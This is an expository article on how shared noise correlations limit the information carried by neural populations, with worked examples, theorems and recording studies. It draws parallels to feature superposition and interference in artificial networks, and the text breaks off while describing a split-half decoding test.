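# Information-limiting noise correlations and interference between superposed features in neural networks

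## What are noise correlations, and what is superposition?

Noise correlations are variations in neural activity that several neurons share when an animal repeatedly encounters the same stimulus. Neuroscientists study them because they affect how much information a population of neurons carries. Some shared noise cancels out when enough neurons contribute, but some does not. Superposition is a way artificial neural networks appear to store information, in which a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. As a result, a reading of one property also picks up traces of the others, an effect called interference.

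Research on noise correlations and research on superposition developed separately, but they address a similar problem. In both, an observer tries to recover one quantity from the joint activity of many units, and that activity also depends on something else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which used small trained networks to give the idea of superposition its present form, already noted its similarity to the population codes of neuroscience. How similar the two problems are depends on details that take some mathematics to explain.

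### Neurons, noise and the signal direction

A neuron's tuning curve is the graph of its average response against the stimulus. For example, when an animal sees stripes at different angles, the average response of a neuron in its visual cortex rises near some angles and falls away from them. Tuning varies between neurons. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) while stripes drifted across a screen in one of eight directions. On average, 18% of the neurons were tuned to the direction of drift, 48% were tuned to the orientation of the stripes but not the direction, and 34% had no appreciable tuning.

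A tuning curve shows a neuron's average response to each stimulus, and noise is the scatter of single-trial responses around that average. What counts as noise depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Ye and Wessel (2025), in *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry*, wanted to decode a rat's location and running speed, so they counted the effects of everything else, including emotional state, as noise. Noise in this sense is any variation in the response while the stimulus stays the same, and it need not be fundamentally random.

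For a population of N neurons, let f(s) be the list of average responses to a stimulus s. The noise covariance Σ is an N × N matrix. Its diagonal entries are the neurons' variances, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two neurons' responses vary together around their averages. A noise correlation is one of these off-diagonal entries divided by the geometric mean of the two neurons' variances, so it lies between −1 and 1. Signal correlation is the similarity of two neurons' tuning, and a pair can have either kind of correlation without the other.

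When the stimulus changes very slightly, the average activity moves in some direction in the N-dimensional space of responses. This is the signal direction, f′, and its entries are the slopes of the N tuning curves at s.

How well can anyone detect the change? Take a readout that multiplies each neuron's deviation from its average by a weight and adds up the results. Write the weights as a vector v. The readout is unbiased for small changes if vᵀf′ = 1, because a change of one unit in the stimulus then moves the estimate by one unit on average. From trial to trial the estimate varies with variance vᵀΣv. The weights that make this variance as small as possible, while keeping the estimate unbiased, are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, and the variance they achieve is 1 divided by

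I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

This quantity I is the linear Fisher information, the inverse variance of the best unbiased linear estimate. If I is 0.04 per square degree, the best such estimate of an angle is typically off by 5 degrees.

Linear Fisher information leaves out information that only nonlinear processing can extract, so a low value does not show that the information is missing. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, give the example of faces. V1 neurons carry information about faces, but extracting it takes sophisticated nonlinear processing, so the linear Fisher information about faces in V1 is low.

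When the noise is independent across neurons, Σ is diagonal and I is a sum in which each neuron contributes its squared slope divided by its variance. Doubling the population then doubles the information, on average. Correlations can make the information larger or smaller than this sum.

### The same correlation can help or harm

Ye and Wessel work through the smallest possible case, in which two neurons respond to two stimuli. The neurons' average responses are 1 and 0 to the first stimulus, and 0 and 1 to the second. The change between them is (−1, 1), which serves as f′. Each neuron has a noise variance of 1, and their noise correlation is ρ. The information is then 2/(1 − ρ), which equals 2 without correlation, 10 when ρ = 0.8, and about 1.1 when ρ = −0.8.

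The total noise, the sum of the two variances, is the same in all three cases, but its shape differs. At ρ = 0.8 the two neurons' responses tend to vary up or down together, so the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which both rise and 0.2 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The signal lies along the second direction, where there is little noise.

It would be a mistake to conclude that positive correlations are good and negative ones bad. Hold the correlation at 0.8 and turn the signal instead. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, write the information in a form that makes this easy:

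I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

Here Σᵢ is a sum over the principal directions of the noise, λᵢ is the noise variance along the i-th direction, and θᵢ is the angle between that direction and f′. For the two neurons, |f′|² is 2 and the variances are 1.8 and 0.2. The last column below gives the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach in telling the two stimuli apart, assuming Gaussian noise.

| Noise correlation | Change in average responses | Angle to noisiest direction | Information | Accuracy |
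|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (−1, 1) | 90° | 10 | 94% |
| 0.8 | (1.41, 0) | 45° | 5.6 | 88% |
| 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0° | 1.1 | 70% |
| 0 | any of the above | none | 2 | 76% |

In the second row, the second neuron has no tuning and would be useless by itself. Yet adding it raises the information from 2 to 5.6, because a readout can use its deviations to estimate and subtract much of the first neuron's noise. This is why Kafashan and colleagues kept their untuned neurons in the analysis.

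A positive correlation ρ lowers the information only when the signal lies close enough to the noisiest direction. Setting the formula equal to 2, its value without correlation, shows that the angle θ between the two must satisfy cos²θ > (1 + ρ)/2. For very weak correlations, θ must be less than about 45 degrees, and for ρ = 0.8, less than about 18 degrees. Perhaps surprisingly, stronger correlations are harmful over a narrower range of angles.

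The same asymmetry holds in populations of any size. In *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014) proved that noise correlations always raise the linear Fisher information if they have the opposite sign to the signal correlations for every pair of neurons. When the signs agree, noise correlations are guaranteed to lower the information only if they are very weak. Stronger ones can raise it above its level with independent noise.

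Harmful alignment between noise and signal occurs in brains. Ye and Wessel analysed grid cells, which fire when a rat is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. They compared these cells with imaginary ones that had the same variances but no correlations, so the total noise was the same. In the real cells, correlations put more of the noise along the directions that encode location, and the cells carried less information than the imaginary ones.

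### Features as directions in a network

In an artificial network the activity of a layer on a given input is a vector h of m numbers, the activation. Much work on interpreting networks starts from the hypothesis that h is approximately a sum in which each property of the input contributes its own direction:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

There are d features, such as whether a text is in French. The number fᵢ is the value of feature i on a given input, the vector wᵢ is its feature direction, and σ² is the variance of each feature's value across inputs. (The feature value fᵢ is unrelated to f(s), the average response of a neural population.) As Elhage and colleagues point out, the hypothesis only requires the step from features to activations to be linear, so a feature can be a complicated nonlinear function of the input.

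An m-dimensional space has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. So if each of d features has a direction, and d is larger than m, at least two of the directions must overlap, meaning their inner product is not zero. These overlaps can be small in a high-dimensional space, which has room for many more than m directions that are almost at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

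Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a final step, called a ReLU, that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

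Superposition requires more than overlap, though. If two features had exactly the same direction, h would contain only their sum and no readout could separate them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) therefore require that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover all their values, leaving at most a small fraction of each one's variance unexplained. Sets that meet this definition typically have more features than dimensions, but the definition doesn't require it.

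What does the overlap do to a readout? Let vᵢ be the weights that a linear readout uses for feature i. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, split the result into three terms:

vᵢᵀh = (vᵢᵀwᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢᵀwⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢᵀξ

The first term is the signal. The second is the interference, or cross-talk, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with the readout's weights. The third is a residual term, where ξ is the part of the activation that the features do not account for, whether that is structure the model leaves out or real noise. In the toy networks ξ is zero.

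The pentagon gives a feel for the sizes. Read feature 1 along its own direction, so that v₁ = w₁, and let all directions have length 1. The two neighbouring directions stand at 72 degrees and overlap with it by 0.31. The two far ones stand at 144 degrees and overlap by −0.81. If a neighbour alone is active with value 1, the readout returns 0.31 for a feature that is absent. If all five features vary independently with variance σ², the cross-talk has a variance of 1.5σ², half as much again as the signal. A linear readout of this kind would be hopeless on such inputs. Sparse inputs are kinder, because there is often only one active feature and the ReLU deletes the negative readings. (How far a better choice of linear weights could go is a separate matter, and it has a definite limit.)

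Cross-talk is not always an error. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in stretches of Wikipedia text. The direction for "Christmas" partly aligned with the direction for "December", so a passage containing "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". Since the words tend to occur together, this usually moved the reading toward the correct value. As with the correlation between the two neurons above, the size of the overlap alone does not determine whether it helps.

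### A neuron that responds to several features

Many individual neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated features. These neurons are called polysemantic, and superposition was one proposed explanation of why they exist. But a polysemantic neuron does not by itself show superposition. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons and two features. Each feature starts with its own neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activity is then 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second's is 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both neurons respond to both features. But the feature directions are still at right angles, so a readout along the first direction returns f₁ exactly, with no cross-talk, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

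Polysemanticity depends on how features are oriented relative to the neuron axes, while superposition depends on how they are oriented relative to one another. In some layers, an activation function is applied to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues note that this distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Still, we cannot count the overlaps between features by counting how many features a neuron responds to.

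*Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) reviews similar cells in higher brain areas, which respond to mixtures of sensory and task variables, and argues that nonlinear mixtures can make information easier for a linear readout to extract. Linear Fisher information, I, doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating f′ and the noise together leaves it unchanged. In both brains and artificial networks, how well a signal can be read depends on the angle between its direction and the directions of the noise or other features that interfere with it.

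Two obvious ways to reduce the effect of noise in a neural population are to record more neurons, which averages out independent noise, and to choose better weights, which is how the untuned neuron in the example helped. Neither helps against differential correlations, a kind of shared noise that changes the population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. Interference in a network comes from the values of other features, and the network may contain no randomness. But a readout of 0.31 for feature i is similarly ambiguous, because the feature may be weakly present or a neighbour may be strongly present. The question is whether more neurons or a better readout can remove interference.

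## Which noise correlations cap the information a population can carry?

Small groups of neurons can have detection thresholds close to those of the whole animal, although the animal has far more neurons to draw on. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) proposed that when neurons share noise, averaging over more of them soon stops improving detection. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) presents this explanation with a simple model.

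The model has N identical neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent. A neuron fires with probability p(A) when the animal sees stimulus A and p(B) when it sees stimulus B, and every pair has the same noise correlation c. Since the neurons are interchangeable, a readout only needs to count how many of them fire. The average count differs between the two stimuli by N|p(A) − p(B)|. The variance of the count is N[1 + (N − 1)c]p(1 − p), where p lies somewhere between p(A) and p(B). Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio, which does for two separate stimuli roughly what linear Fisher information does for a very small change:

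SNR = N [p(A) − p(B)]² / ([1 + (N − 1)c] p(1 − p))

Without correlation, this ratio grows in proportion to N. With any positive c, it levels off once N is well above 1/c. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke take c = 0.1, with p and the difference p(A) − p(B) both about 0.5. A hundred neurons then reach a ratio of 9, and adding one more raises it by less than 0.01. A thousand neurons reach 10, whereas independent neurons would reach 100 with a hundred neurons and 1,000 with a thousand.

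These values of c were realistic. *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 in visual area MT of monkeys watching moving dots. Based on these estimates, some neuroscientists had suggested that accuracy stops improving beyond about 100 neurons.

### Varied tuning

The conclusion depends on the model's assumption that all neurons have the same tuning. Abbott and Dayan start with two ways of combining N neurons that each have a noise variance of 1 and share a uniform correlation c. The variance of their average is [1 + c(N − 1)]/N, which never falls below c. But if a readout adds half of the responses, subtracts the other half and divides by N, the shared noise cancels and the variance is (1 − c)/N, which keeps shrinking as N grows.

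Subtraction also cancels the signal if all neurons have the same tuning. If they differ, some of the signal survives. Let the slopes of the tuning curves have mean a and standard deviation b across neurons. Abbott and Dayan's formula for the information can then be written as a sum of two terms:

I = N a² / (1 − c + Nc) + N b² / (1 − c)

The first term levels off at a²/c, which is the ceiling from 1994. The second grows without limit unless b is zero. With c = 0.1 and an average slope of 0.1 per degree, the information never exceeds 0.1 per square degree if all slopes are equal. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.03, the information is about 0.19 with 100 neurons, 1.1 with 1,000 and 10 with 10,000.

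To use the second term, a readout has to give positive weights to neurons with steep slopes and negative weights to neurons with shallow ones. Plain averaging would still be subject to the earlier limit, as Abbott and Dayan point out.

Abbott and Dayan also found the same result for noise that grows with a neuron's firing rate, unless the tuning curves are scaled copies of one another. In a third case, they modeled the tendency of neurons with similar tuning to share more noise. They ordered the neurons by preferred stimulus and set the correlation between neurons i and j to ρ^|i−j|, which falls as the neurons get farther apart in that order. In large populations, stronger correlations of this kind lowered the information, but it still grew in proportion to N unless ρ approached 1 as the population grew, for instance as ρ = q^(1/N) with a fixed q between 0 and 1.

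That exception describes an ordinary situation. With ρ = q^(1/N), the correlation between two neurons is q^(|i−j|/N), so it depends on how far apart their preferences are within the whole range of stimuli, not on how many other neurons lie between them. Yoon and Sompolinsky modelled noise this way in *The Effect of Correlations on the Fisher Information of Population Codes*, with correlations that decay exponentially with the difference between two neurons' preferred orientations. In follow-up work in 2001, Sompolinsky and colleagues found that information in such a population saturates.

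Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke explain that when tuning curves are broad and smooth, both the best readout weights and the shared noise change slowly from one neuron to the next. The noise therefore adds up in much the same pattern as the signal. With N neurons, the variance of the weighted sum grows as N², as fast as the square of the signal, so adding neurons no longer helps.

This limit depends on neurons with similar preferences being nearly interchangeable, but real neurons' tuning curves differ in height and width. Shamir and Sompolinsky (2006) and Ecker, Berens and colleagues (2011) included these differences in their models. The best decoding weights then vary irregularly from neuron to neuron while the shared noise still varies smoothly, so most of the noise cancels and information again grows with the number of neurons.

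Ecker and colleagues found that stronger correlations between similar neurons can substantially improve accuracy in populations of more than a few hundred neurons. They traced the gain to noise entropy, which measures roughly the volume of response space that the noise fills. Raising the correlations without changing each neuron's variance shrinks this volume. When they held noise entropy constant, neither the strength nor the structure of the correlations affected accuracy in very large populations. By this point, the ceiling on information seemed to result from models that assumed overly uniform tuning across neurons.

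### Noise that mimics a change in the stimulus

Varied tuning does not remove differential correlations, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues described in 2014. Suppose that an animal sees stripes at 45 degrees, but on each trial its neurons respond as if the angle were 45 degrees plus a small random error δs. Each neuron's response then shifts by its own slope times δs. In vector form the shift is f′δs, which is exactly what a real change of δs in the stimulus would produce. If the errors have variance ε, they contribute ε f′f′ᵀ to the noise covariance, and the total is

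Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

where Σ₀ is the covariance of all the other noise. The strength ε of the added component has the units of the stimulus squared, here square degrees. Differences in tuning are no help against it, because a neuron with twice the slope also receives twice the noise.

Since an unbiased readout has vᵀf′ = 1, its variance is

vᵀΣv = vᵀΣ₀v + ε(vᵀf′)² = vᵀΣ₀v + ε

Every unbiased readout pays the same penalty ε, so the weights that were best without the extra noise are still best with it. Without it, the lowest possible variance was 1/I₀, where I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′. Now it is 1/I₀ + ε, and the information is

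I = 1/(1/I₀ + ε) = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

As neurons are added, I₀ can grow without limit, but I never exceeds 1/ε.

Suppose the responses of half the neurons rise by 0.1 per degree and those of the other half fall by 0.1 per degree, each neuron has private noise with variance 1, and ε is 1 square degree. Each neuron contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to I₀, so I₀ = 0.01N. The information is then 0.5 per square degree with 100 neurons, 0.909 with 1,000 and 0.990 with 10,000. The typical error of the best estimate falls from 1.4 degrees to just above 1 degree and then stays there.

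The correlations responsible for this are tiny. Two neurons with slopes of the same sign have a covariance of 0.01 and a noise correlation just under 0.01. The correlation is just above −0.01 for neurons with slopes of opposite sign, and the average over all pairs is close to zero. Suppose this noise were replaced with noise that has a uniform correlation of 0.1, ten times as strong. The shared noise would move all neurons up or down together, while the signal moves half of them up and half down, so a readout could cancel the shared noise completely. The information would then be 0.011N, or 111 with 10,000 neurons. Judging the two populations only by the average strength of their correlations would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

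The same algebra explains the 1994 result. If all neurons have the same slope a, noise that they share equally changes their responses in the same way a change in the stimulus would. A uniform correlation c between neurons of variance 1 then includes differential correlations with ε = c/a², so information is limited to 1/ε = a²/c, the ceiling found above.

### How exact the alignment has to be

What if the shared noise points almost, but not quite, along the signal direction? Keep the population from the example, and let the shared noise lie at an angle θ to f′, with the same strength as before. The signal then has two parts. A fraction cos²θ of its squared length lies along the noisy direction, where the variance is 1 + εI₀. The remaining fraction, sin²θ, lies across it, where there is only private noise with variance 1. Adding the two contributions gives

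I = I₀ cos²θ/(1 + εI₀) + I₀ sin²θ

The first term levels off, as before. The second grows in proportion to N for any fixed angle other than zero.

| Neurons | No shared noise | Shared noise along f′ | Shared noise 5° from f′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.978 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.990 | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 8.59 |

An angle θ of 5 degrees between f′ and the noise direction makes almost no difference with 100 neurons, but with 100,000 it lets the information keep growing steadily instead of reaching a cap. A readout can measure the stimulus along the part of f′ perpendicular to the noise, which has length |f′| sin θ. Because |f′| grows as √N, sin θ has to shrink at least as fast as 1/√N for the information to stay finite. If the angle is 5 degrees with 1,000 neurons, it must be no more than about half a degree with 100,000.

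A small angle between shared noise and f′ can matter even in a population of only 100 neurons. In a simulation from *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues, 2017), shared noise about 7 degrees away from f′ had to be about eight times as strong as differential correlations to reduce the information by the same amount.

There is no reason to expect most sources of shared noise to meet such a strict condition. Suppose that an animal's alertness varies from trial to trial, and that each neuron has its own sensitivity to alertness. The angle between this noise and the signal depends on how closely each neuron's sensitivity matches its slope. In a large random sample of neurons, the angle settles at a value that is zero only if the sensitivities are proportional to the slopes. Any independent variation in the sensitivities keeps the angle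 away from zero, and the noise then cannot cap the information by itself.

Moosavi and colleagues worked out when noise with many components caps information, using random subsets of increasing size N drawn from one fixed population. Both |f′|² and the total noise variance grow in proportion to N, so the variance along a single direction cannot grow faster than N. If it grows exactly that fast, that direction contributes only a limited amount of information, because the squared signal along it grows no faster than the noise variance. Directions whose variance grows more slowly let information grow without limit, unless the share of the signal in them shrinks fast enough.

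So a cap requires nearly all of the signal to lie along the noisiest directions, but this isn't sufficient. There may be infinitely many directions whose variance grows in proportion to N, each more slowly than the last, and their limited contributions can still add up to infinity. If the signal were spread over these directions in proportion to their noise, for example, each would contribute the same amount. (Moosavi and colleagues applied this analysis to recordings from mice and concluded that the information there has no cap.)

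### Inherited noise

The main reason to expect such exact alignment in a brain is that a population cannot carry more information about a stimulus than its inputs do. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, and *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* concludes that they must inherit that population's noise along with its signal.

Suppose that 100 input neurons respond to the angle of the stripes in the earlier example, each with a slope of 0.1 per degree and independent noise of variance 1. Their information is 1 per square degree, so the best estimate from their activity is typically off by 1 degree. A large cortical population then receives this estimate, and each neuron responds to it according to its own tuning curve. Because all of these neurons respond to the same wrong angle, their noise contains differential correlations with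 ε = 1 square degree. The cortical population's information can therefore approach 1 per square degree but never exceed it, however many neurons it has.

The input neurons in this example have no noise correlations. Correlations arise downstream because many neurons draw on the same limited evidence. A nonlinear stage can raise the linear Fisher information by making information easier to read out, but it cannot create information that the input lacked.

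*Origin of information-limiting noise correlations* (Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget, 2015) describes a more realistic version, in which a network of V1 neurons extracts orientation from a noisy image. The network's noise correlations resembled those found in experiments, and its accuracy was consistent with behaviour. The model didn't need poor wiring, a poor readout or random fluctuations inside the brain to produce these results. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that poor wiring and internal fluctuations could lower the ceiling further, but would affect the correlations differently, so experiments could in principle distinguish them.

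Later stages pass this kind of noise on. If the next population receives weighted sums of the first one's activity, the weights transform the signal and the noise in the same way, so the noise still looks like a change in the stimulus and ε stays the same.

Zylberberg and colleagues compared populations that carry equal information and asked how much of it survives when the next stage adds its own noise. They found that when neurons respond linearly, differential correlations preserve at least as much information as any other noise structure. Some other structures do equally well, but only if they suit the wiring and noise of the next stage.

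Suppose the next stage adds independent noise of variance 1 to each of the 10,000 neurons with differential correlations, whose information was 0.990. I₀ falls from 100 to 50, but the information only falls to 0.980. A population of 99 neurons with only private noise also starts at 0.990, but the same added noise cuts its information to 0.495. Differential correlations are thus the most damaging kind of noise for the information a population holds, but the information that remains is very hard to destroy. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that finding such correlations in a brain might be a sign that its code favours robustness. The correlations might also just reflect limited input.

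### Are differential correlations the only kind that cap information?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed that information is limited by shared noise along the direction that encodes the stimulus, and much of the later literature adopted this view. Le and Wei (2026), for example, describe an emerging view that such noise is the key limit on coding capacity. But Moosavi and colleagues point out that the original proof covered only particular noise covariances. In 2026 they proved a more general statement and showed where it fails.

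Their theorem concerns subsampling, in which an observer reads larger and larger subsets of one fixed population. Adding neurons can never reduce the information, since a readout can give a new neuron a weight of zero. If the information I_N from N neurons keeps rising toward a finite limit I∞ without reaching it, then according to the theorem the noise covariance must have the form Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ with ε = 1/I∞.

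To prove this, we subtract ε f′f′ᵀ from Σ and call the remainder Σ₀, which is a valid noise covariance if every readout has positive variance under it. A readout that doesn't respond to the stimulus has the same variance under Σ₀ as under Σ. Any other readout can be rescaled to be unbiased, and the subtraction then lowers its variance by ε = 1/I∞. Its variance stays positive because an unbiased readout has a variance of at least 1/I_N under Σ, which is larger than 1/I∞ since I_N is below I∞. The information under Σ₀ alone is I_N/(1 − I_N/I∞), which grows without limit as I_N approaches I∞.

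In principle, if recording ever more neurons from the same brain area would yield only finite information, the area has differential correlations, and there is no need to search for them separately. The theorem shows that the noise can be split into a part that mimics the stimulus and a part that averages away. This split is possible whatever produced the noise, so the theorem doesn't identify the cause. An error inherited from the eye is one possible source.

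The assumption that I_N lies below its limit holds for subsets of a fixed population because each subset contains the smaller ones. It can fail across separate populations of different sizes, or when a population grows and the new neurons change how the existing ones behave. Moosavi and colleagues mention the growth of new neurons in the brain as a possible case, and artificial networks trained at different widths are another.

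Information can be capped without any correlations if each neuron becomes noisier as the population grows. Suppose every neuron has a slope of 0.1 per degree and independent noise with variance 0.01(N − 1). The information is then N/(N − 1), which is 2 with two neurons, 1.01 with 100, and falls toward 1 as N increases. If we subtract f′f′ᵀ/I∞ from this covariance, the variance along f′ becomes negative, so the remainder is not the covariance of any possible noise. The information stays finite here because each neuron gets noisier, which cannot happen when an observer merely records more neurons from the same brain.

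### Fisher information and Shannon information

All of these results use linear Fisher information, which concerns only very small changes in the stimulus. Shannon's mutual information measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus on average, over the whole range of stimuli. A given kind of noise can reduce one measure without reducing the other.

When errors are small, they agree that differential correlations impose a limit. Suppose the stripes are equally likely to have any angle in a 180-degree range, and the population from the earlier example is equally accurate at every angle. If the errors are Gaussian, the response carries about 4.9 bits about the angle with 100 neurons and 5.4 bits with 10,000, and adding more neurons barely increases this. Without the shared noise, the figures would be 5.4 and 8.8 bits, and they would keep rising with N, though only logarithmically.

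In *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024) simulated two neurons that encode an angle, with Gaussian noise containing a differential component at every angle. They compared this pair with an uncorrelated pair that had the same individual variances. The correlation always lowered the Fisher information, but it raised the Shannon information once it was strong enough.

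Mahuas and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the path that the average responses follow as the stimulus changes. Suppose the average responses of the two neurons lie on a circle of radius 10, with the stimulus determining the position on it. Differential noise pushes the response along the tangent. A small push leaves it almost on the circle, where it looks like the response to a slightly different stimulus. But a push of 10 units moves it to a distance of 14.1 from the centre, 45 degrees away from the true angle. If there is little other noise, an observer can tell from the distance how large the push was, but not its direction, so the true stimulus must lie about 45 degrees to one side or the other of the observed angle. Fisher information doesn't capture this, because it treats the circle as a straight line near each stimulus.

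The benefit disappears when the two neurons' tuning is perfectly correlated. Their average responses then lie on a straight line, and noise that shifts the responses along this line can't be distinguished from a change in the stimulus. Mahuas and colleagues found that in this case differential correlations always lower the Shannon information too.

The finding weakens the claim that these correlations are always the worst possible, but it does not show that adding differential noise to a population helps. Both pairs of neurons in the comparison have the same amount of noise, so it shows only that correlated noise can be better than uncorrelated noise of equal strength. The benefit also depends on the noise moving responses off the curve. An error inherited from the input would not do that, because neurons responding to the wrong angle give the response that belongs to that angle. The response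 moves around the circle at the same distance from the centre, so an observer cannot tell how large the error was. If all angles are equally likely, larger errors of this kind cannot increase the Shannon information.

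## Do recordings from brains show such a cap?

Several teams have reported signs of a cap in recordings from mice and monkeys, but two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about the same mouse neurons. To check for a cap, researchers record many neurons at once, compute the information in larger and larger subsets, and see whether it levels off. Some sources of error can hide a cap, and others can create a false one.

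### Why a cap is hard to see

Differential correlations can be tiny, as in the earlier example, where they gave pairs of neurons a noise correlation of 0.01. A correlation estimated from T trials is typically off by about 1/√T, so reducing the error for a single pair to 0.01 takes about 10,000 repeats of one stimulus. Other sources of shared noise, such as changes in alertness, can add much larger correlations.

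Larger correlations are easier to find, but it is harder to tell whether they cap information. In *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, Smith and Parker (2021) recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4, while monkeys judged depth. Within each area, neurons with similar depth tuning shared more noise, and changes in these correlations just before the event the monkeys had to detect were associated with changes in their accuracy. This pattern could cap information, but it does not have to, as the models with varied tuning showed. Most researchers therefore measure how information grows with N instead.

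Computing f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ requires estimating the noise covariance Σ, and using too few trials makes the information look too large. Moosavi and colleagues note that the smallest noise variances come out too small and the largest too large. The errors in the small ones matter more because the formula divides by them. With Gaussian noise, 300 neurons and 300 trials for each of two stimuli, the estimate of Σ⁻¹ is on average twice its true value. This overestimate grows with the number of neurons, so it can hide a cap. Once neurons outnumber trials, the estimated covariance has no inverse.

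Researchers can avoid this exaggeration by training a decoder and measuring its errors on new trials. But the performance of a decoder with poor weights can level off while the information in the population keeps growing. For example, information has no cap in the earlier population whose shared noise lies 5 degrees from f′. With 100,000 neurons, the best readout reaches an information of 8.59 per square degree. A decoder that ignores the correlations and weights each neuron by its slope has an error variance of 1/I₀ + ε cos²θ, so the information it recovers never exceeds 1.01 per square degree, however many neurons it reads. A decoder that can in principle use the correlations may also level off, because finding good weights for thousands of neurons takes many trials.

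### Signs of saturation

Kafashan and colleagues showed four mice faint drifting gratings, repeating each direction hundreds of times, and measured how well V1 activity separated directions 45 degrees apart. The information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. They then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes noise correlations but preserves each neuron's variability. In the shuffled data, the information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

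To estimate a cap from a few hundred neurons, they assumed that I₀ = cN, where c is the information each neuron would add on average if there were no limiting noise. With differential correlations, the information I_N in N neurons then satisfies

1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

A plot of 1/I_N against 1/N should therefore be a straight line, and its height at 1/N = 0 is 1/I∞, the inverse of the cap. The data fell almost exactly on straight lines, and their height at 1/N = 0 was always significantly greater than zero.

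According to this formula, a population needs 19I∞/c neurons to reach 95% of the cap. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that number to be in the tens of thousands, while mouse V1 has hundreds of thousands of neurons. But their estimate extrapolates far beyond their recordings. If the true figure is 20,000, the formula implies that the 329 neurons in their average recording hold only about 24% of the limiting information.

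The redundancy didn't come from a small group of especially good neurons. For one pair of directions, the most useful 30% of neurons held 90% of the recorded information, but the same neurons held only about 55% of it for a neighbouring pair. In a separate experiment, two mice saw gratings at both 10% and 25% contrast. The higher contrast raised the information in the recorded neurons for most pairs of directions in four sessions, and in three of these the estimated cap rose too. We would expect this if the cap came from limited input, but four sessions are not much evidence.

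Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) recorded more neurons with fewer repeats. They built a microscope with 16 laser beams and followed up to 2,191 neurons at once in the visual cortex of five mice. The mice saw moving gratings tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other, each shown 217 to 332 times. With so few trials they couldn't invert the full covariance, so they first reduced the activity to the five dimensions most closely related to the stimulus. They concluded that correlated noise limited the information in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The largest noise component was nearly perpendicular to the signal and did little to limit information, while the components that did limit it were about ten times smaller.

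Bartolo and colleagues (2020) implanted eight electrode arrays in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, of each of two macaques. They recorded more than 500 neurons at once while the animals moved their eyes to a target on the left or right. The average noise correlation was only about 0.001, yet the information grew much more slowly than the number of neurons. Shuffling the trials made the growth linear.

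The shuffling shows that noise correlations reduce the information in populations of these sizes. It doesn't show a cap, because information can grow more slowly than N without levelling off. In their main model comparison, Kafashan and colleagues tested a capped curve against growth in proportion to N, which leaves out slower unlimited growth. Such growth can be very hard to tell from a cap. In the example with noise 5 degrees from f′, even 1,000 neurons carry only about 8% more information than they would with a true cap.

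### Tens of thousands of neurons

Stringer and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. From this activity they could distinguish orientations about 0.35 degrees apart, a much finer difference than mice detect in behavioural tests. Precision was still improving at the largest population sizes.

Two of their V1 experiments matter for the later dispute. In one, the stripes could have any orientation, and in the other, all orientations lay between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree. Both typically recorded well over 10,000 neurons per session. A decoder's errors only set a lower bound on the information, so steady improvement is compatible with a cap beyond the recorded range.

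### Comparing the errors of two halves

Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, proposed a way to estimate the cap without fitting a growth curve. Their split-half test works as follows:

1. Divide the recorded neurons at random into two halves.
2. Train a separate decoder on each half, so that each estimates the stimulus from its own neurons.
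3. Apply both decoders to the same new trials and record their errors, X₁ and X₂.
4. Compute the covariance of the two errors across trials.
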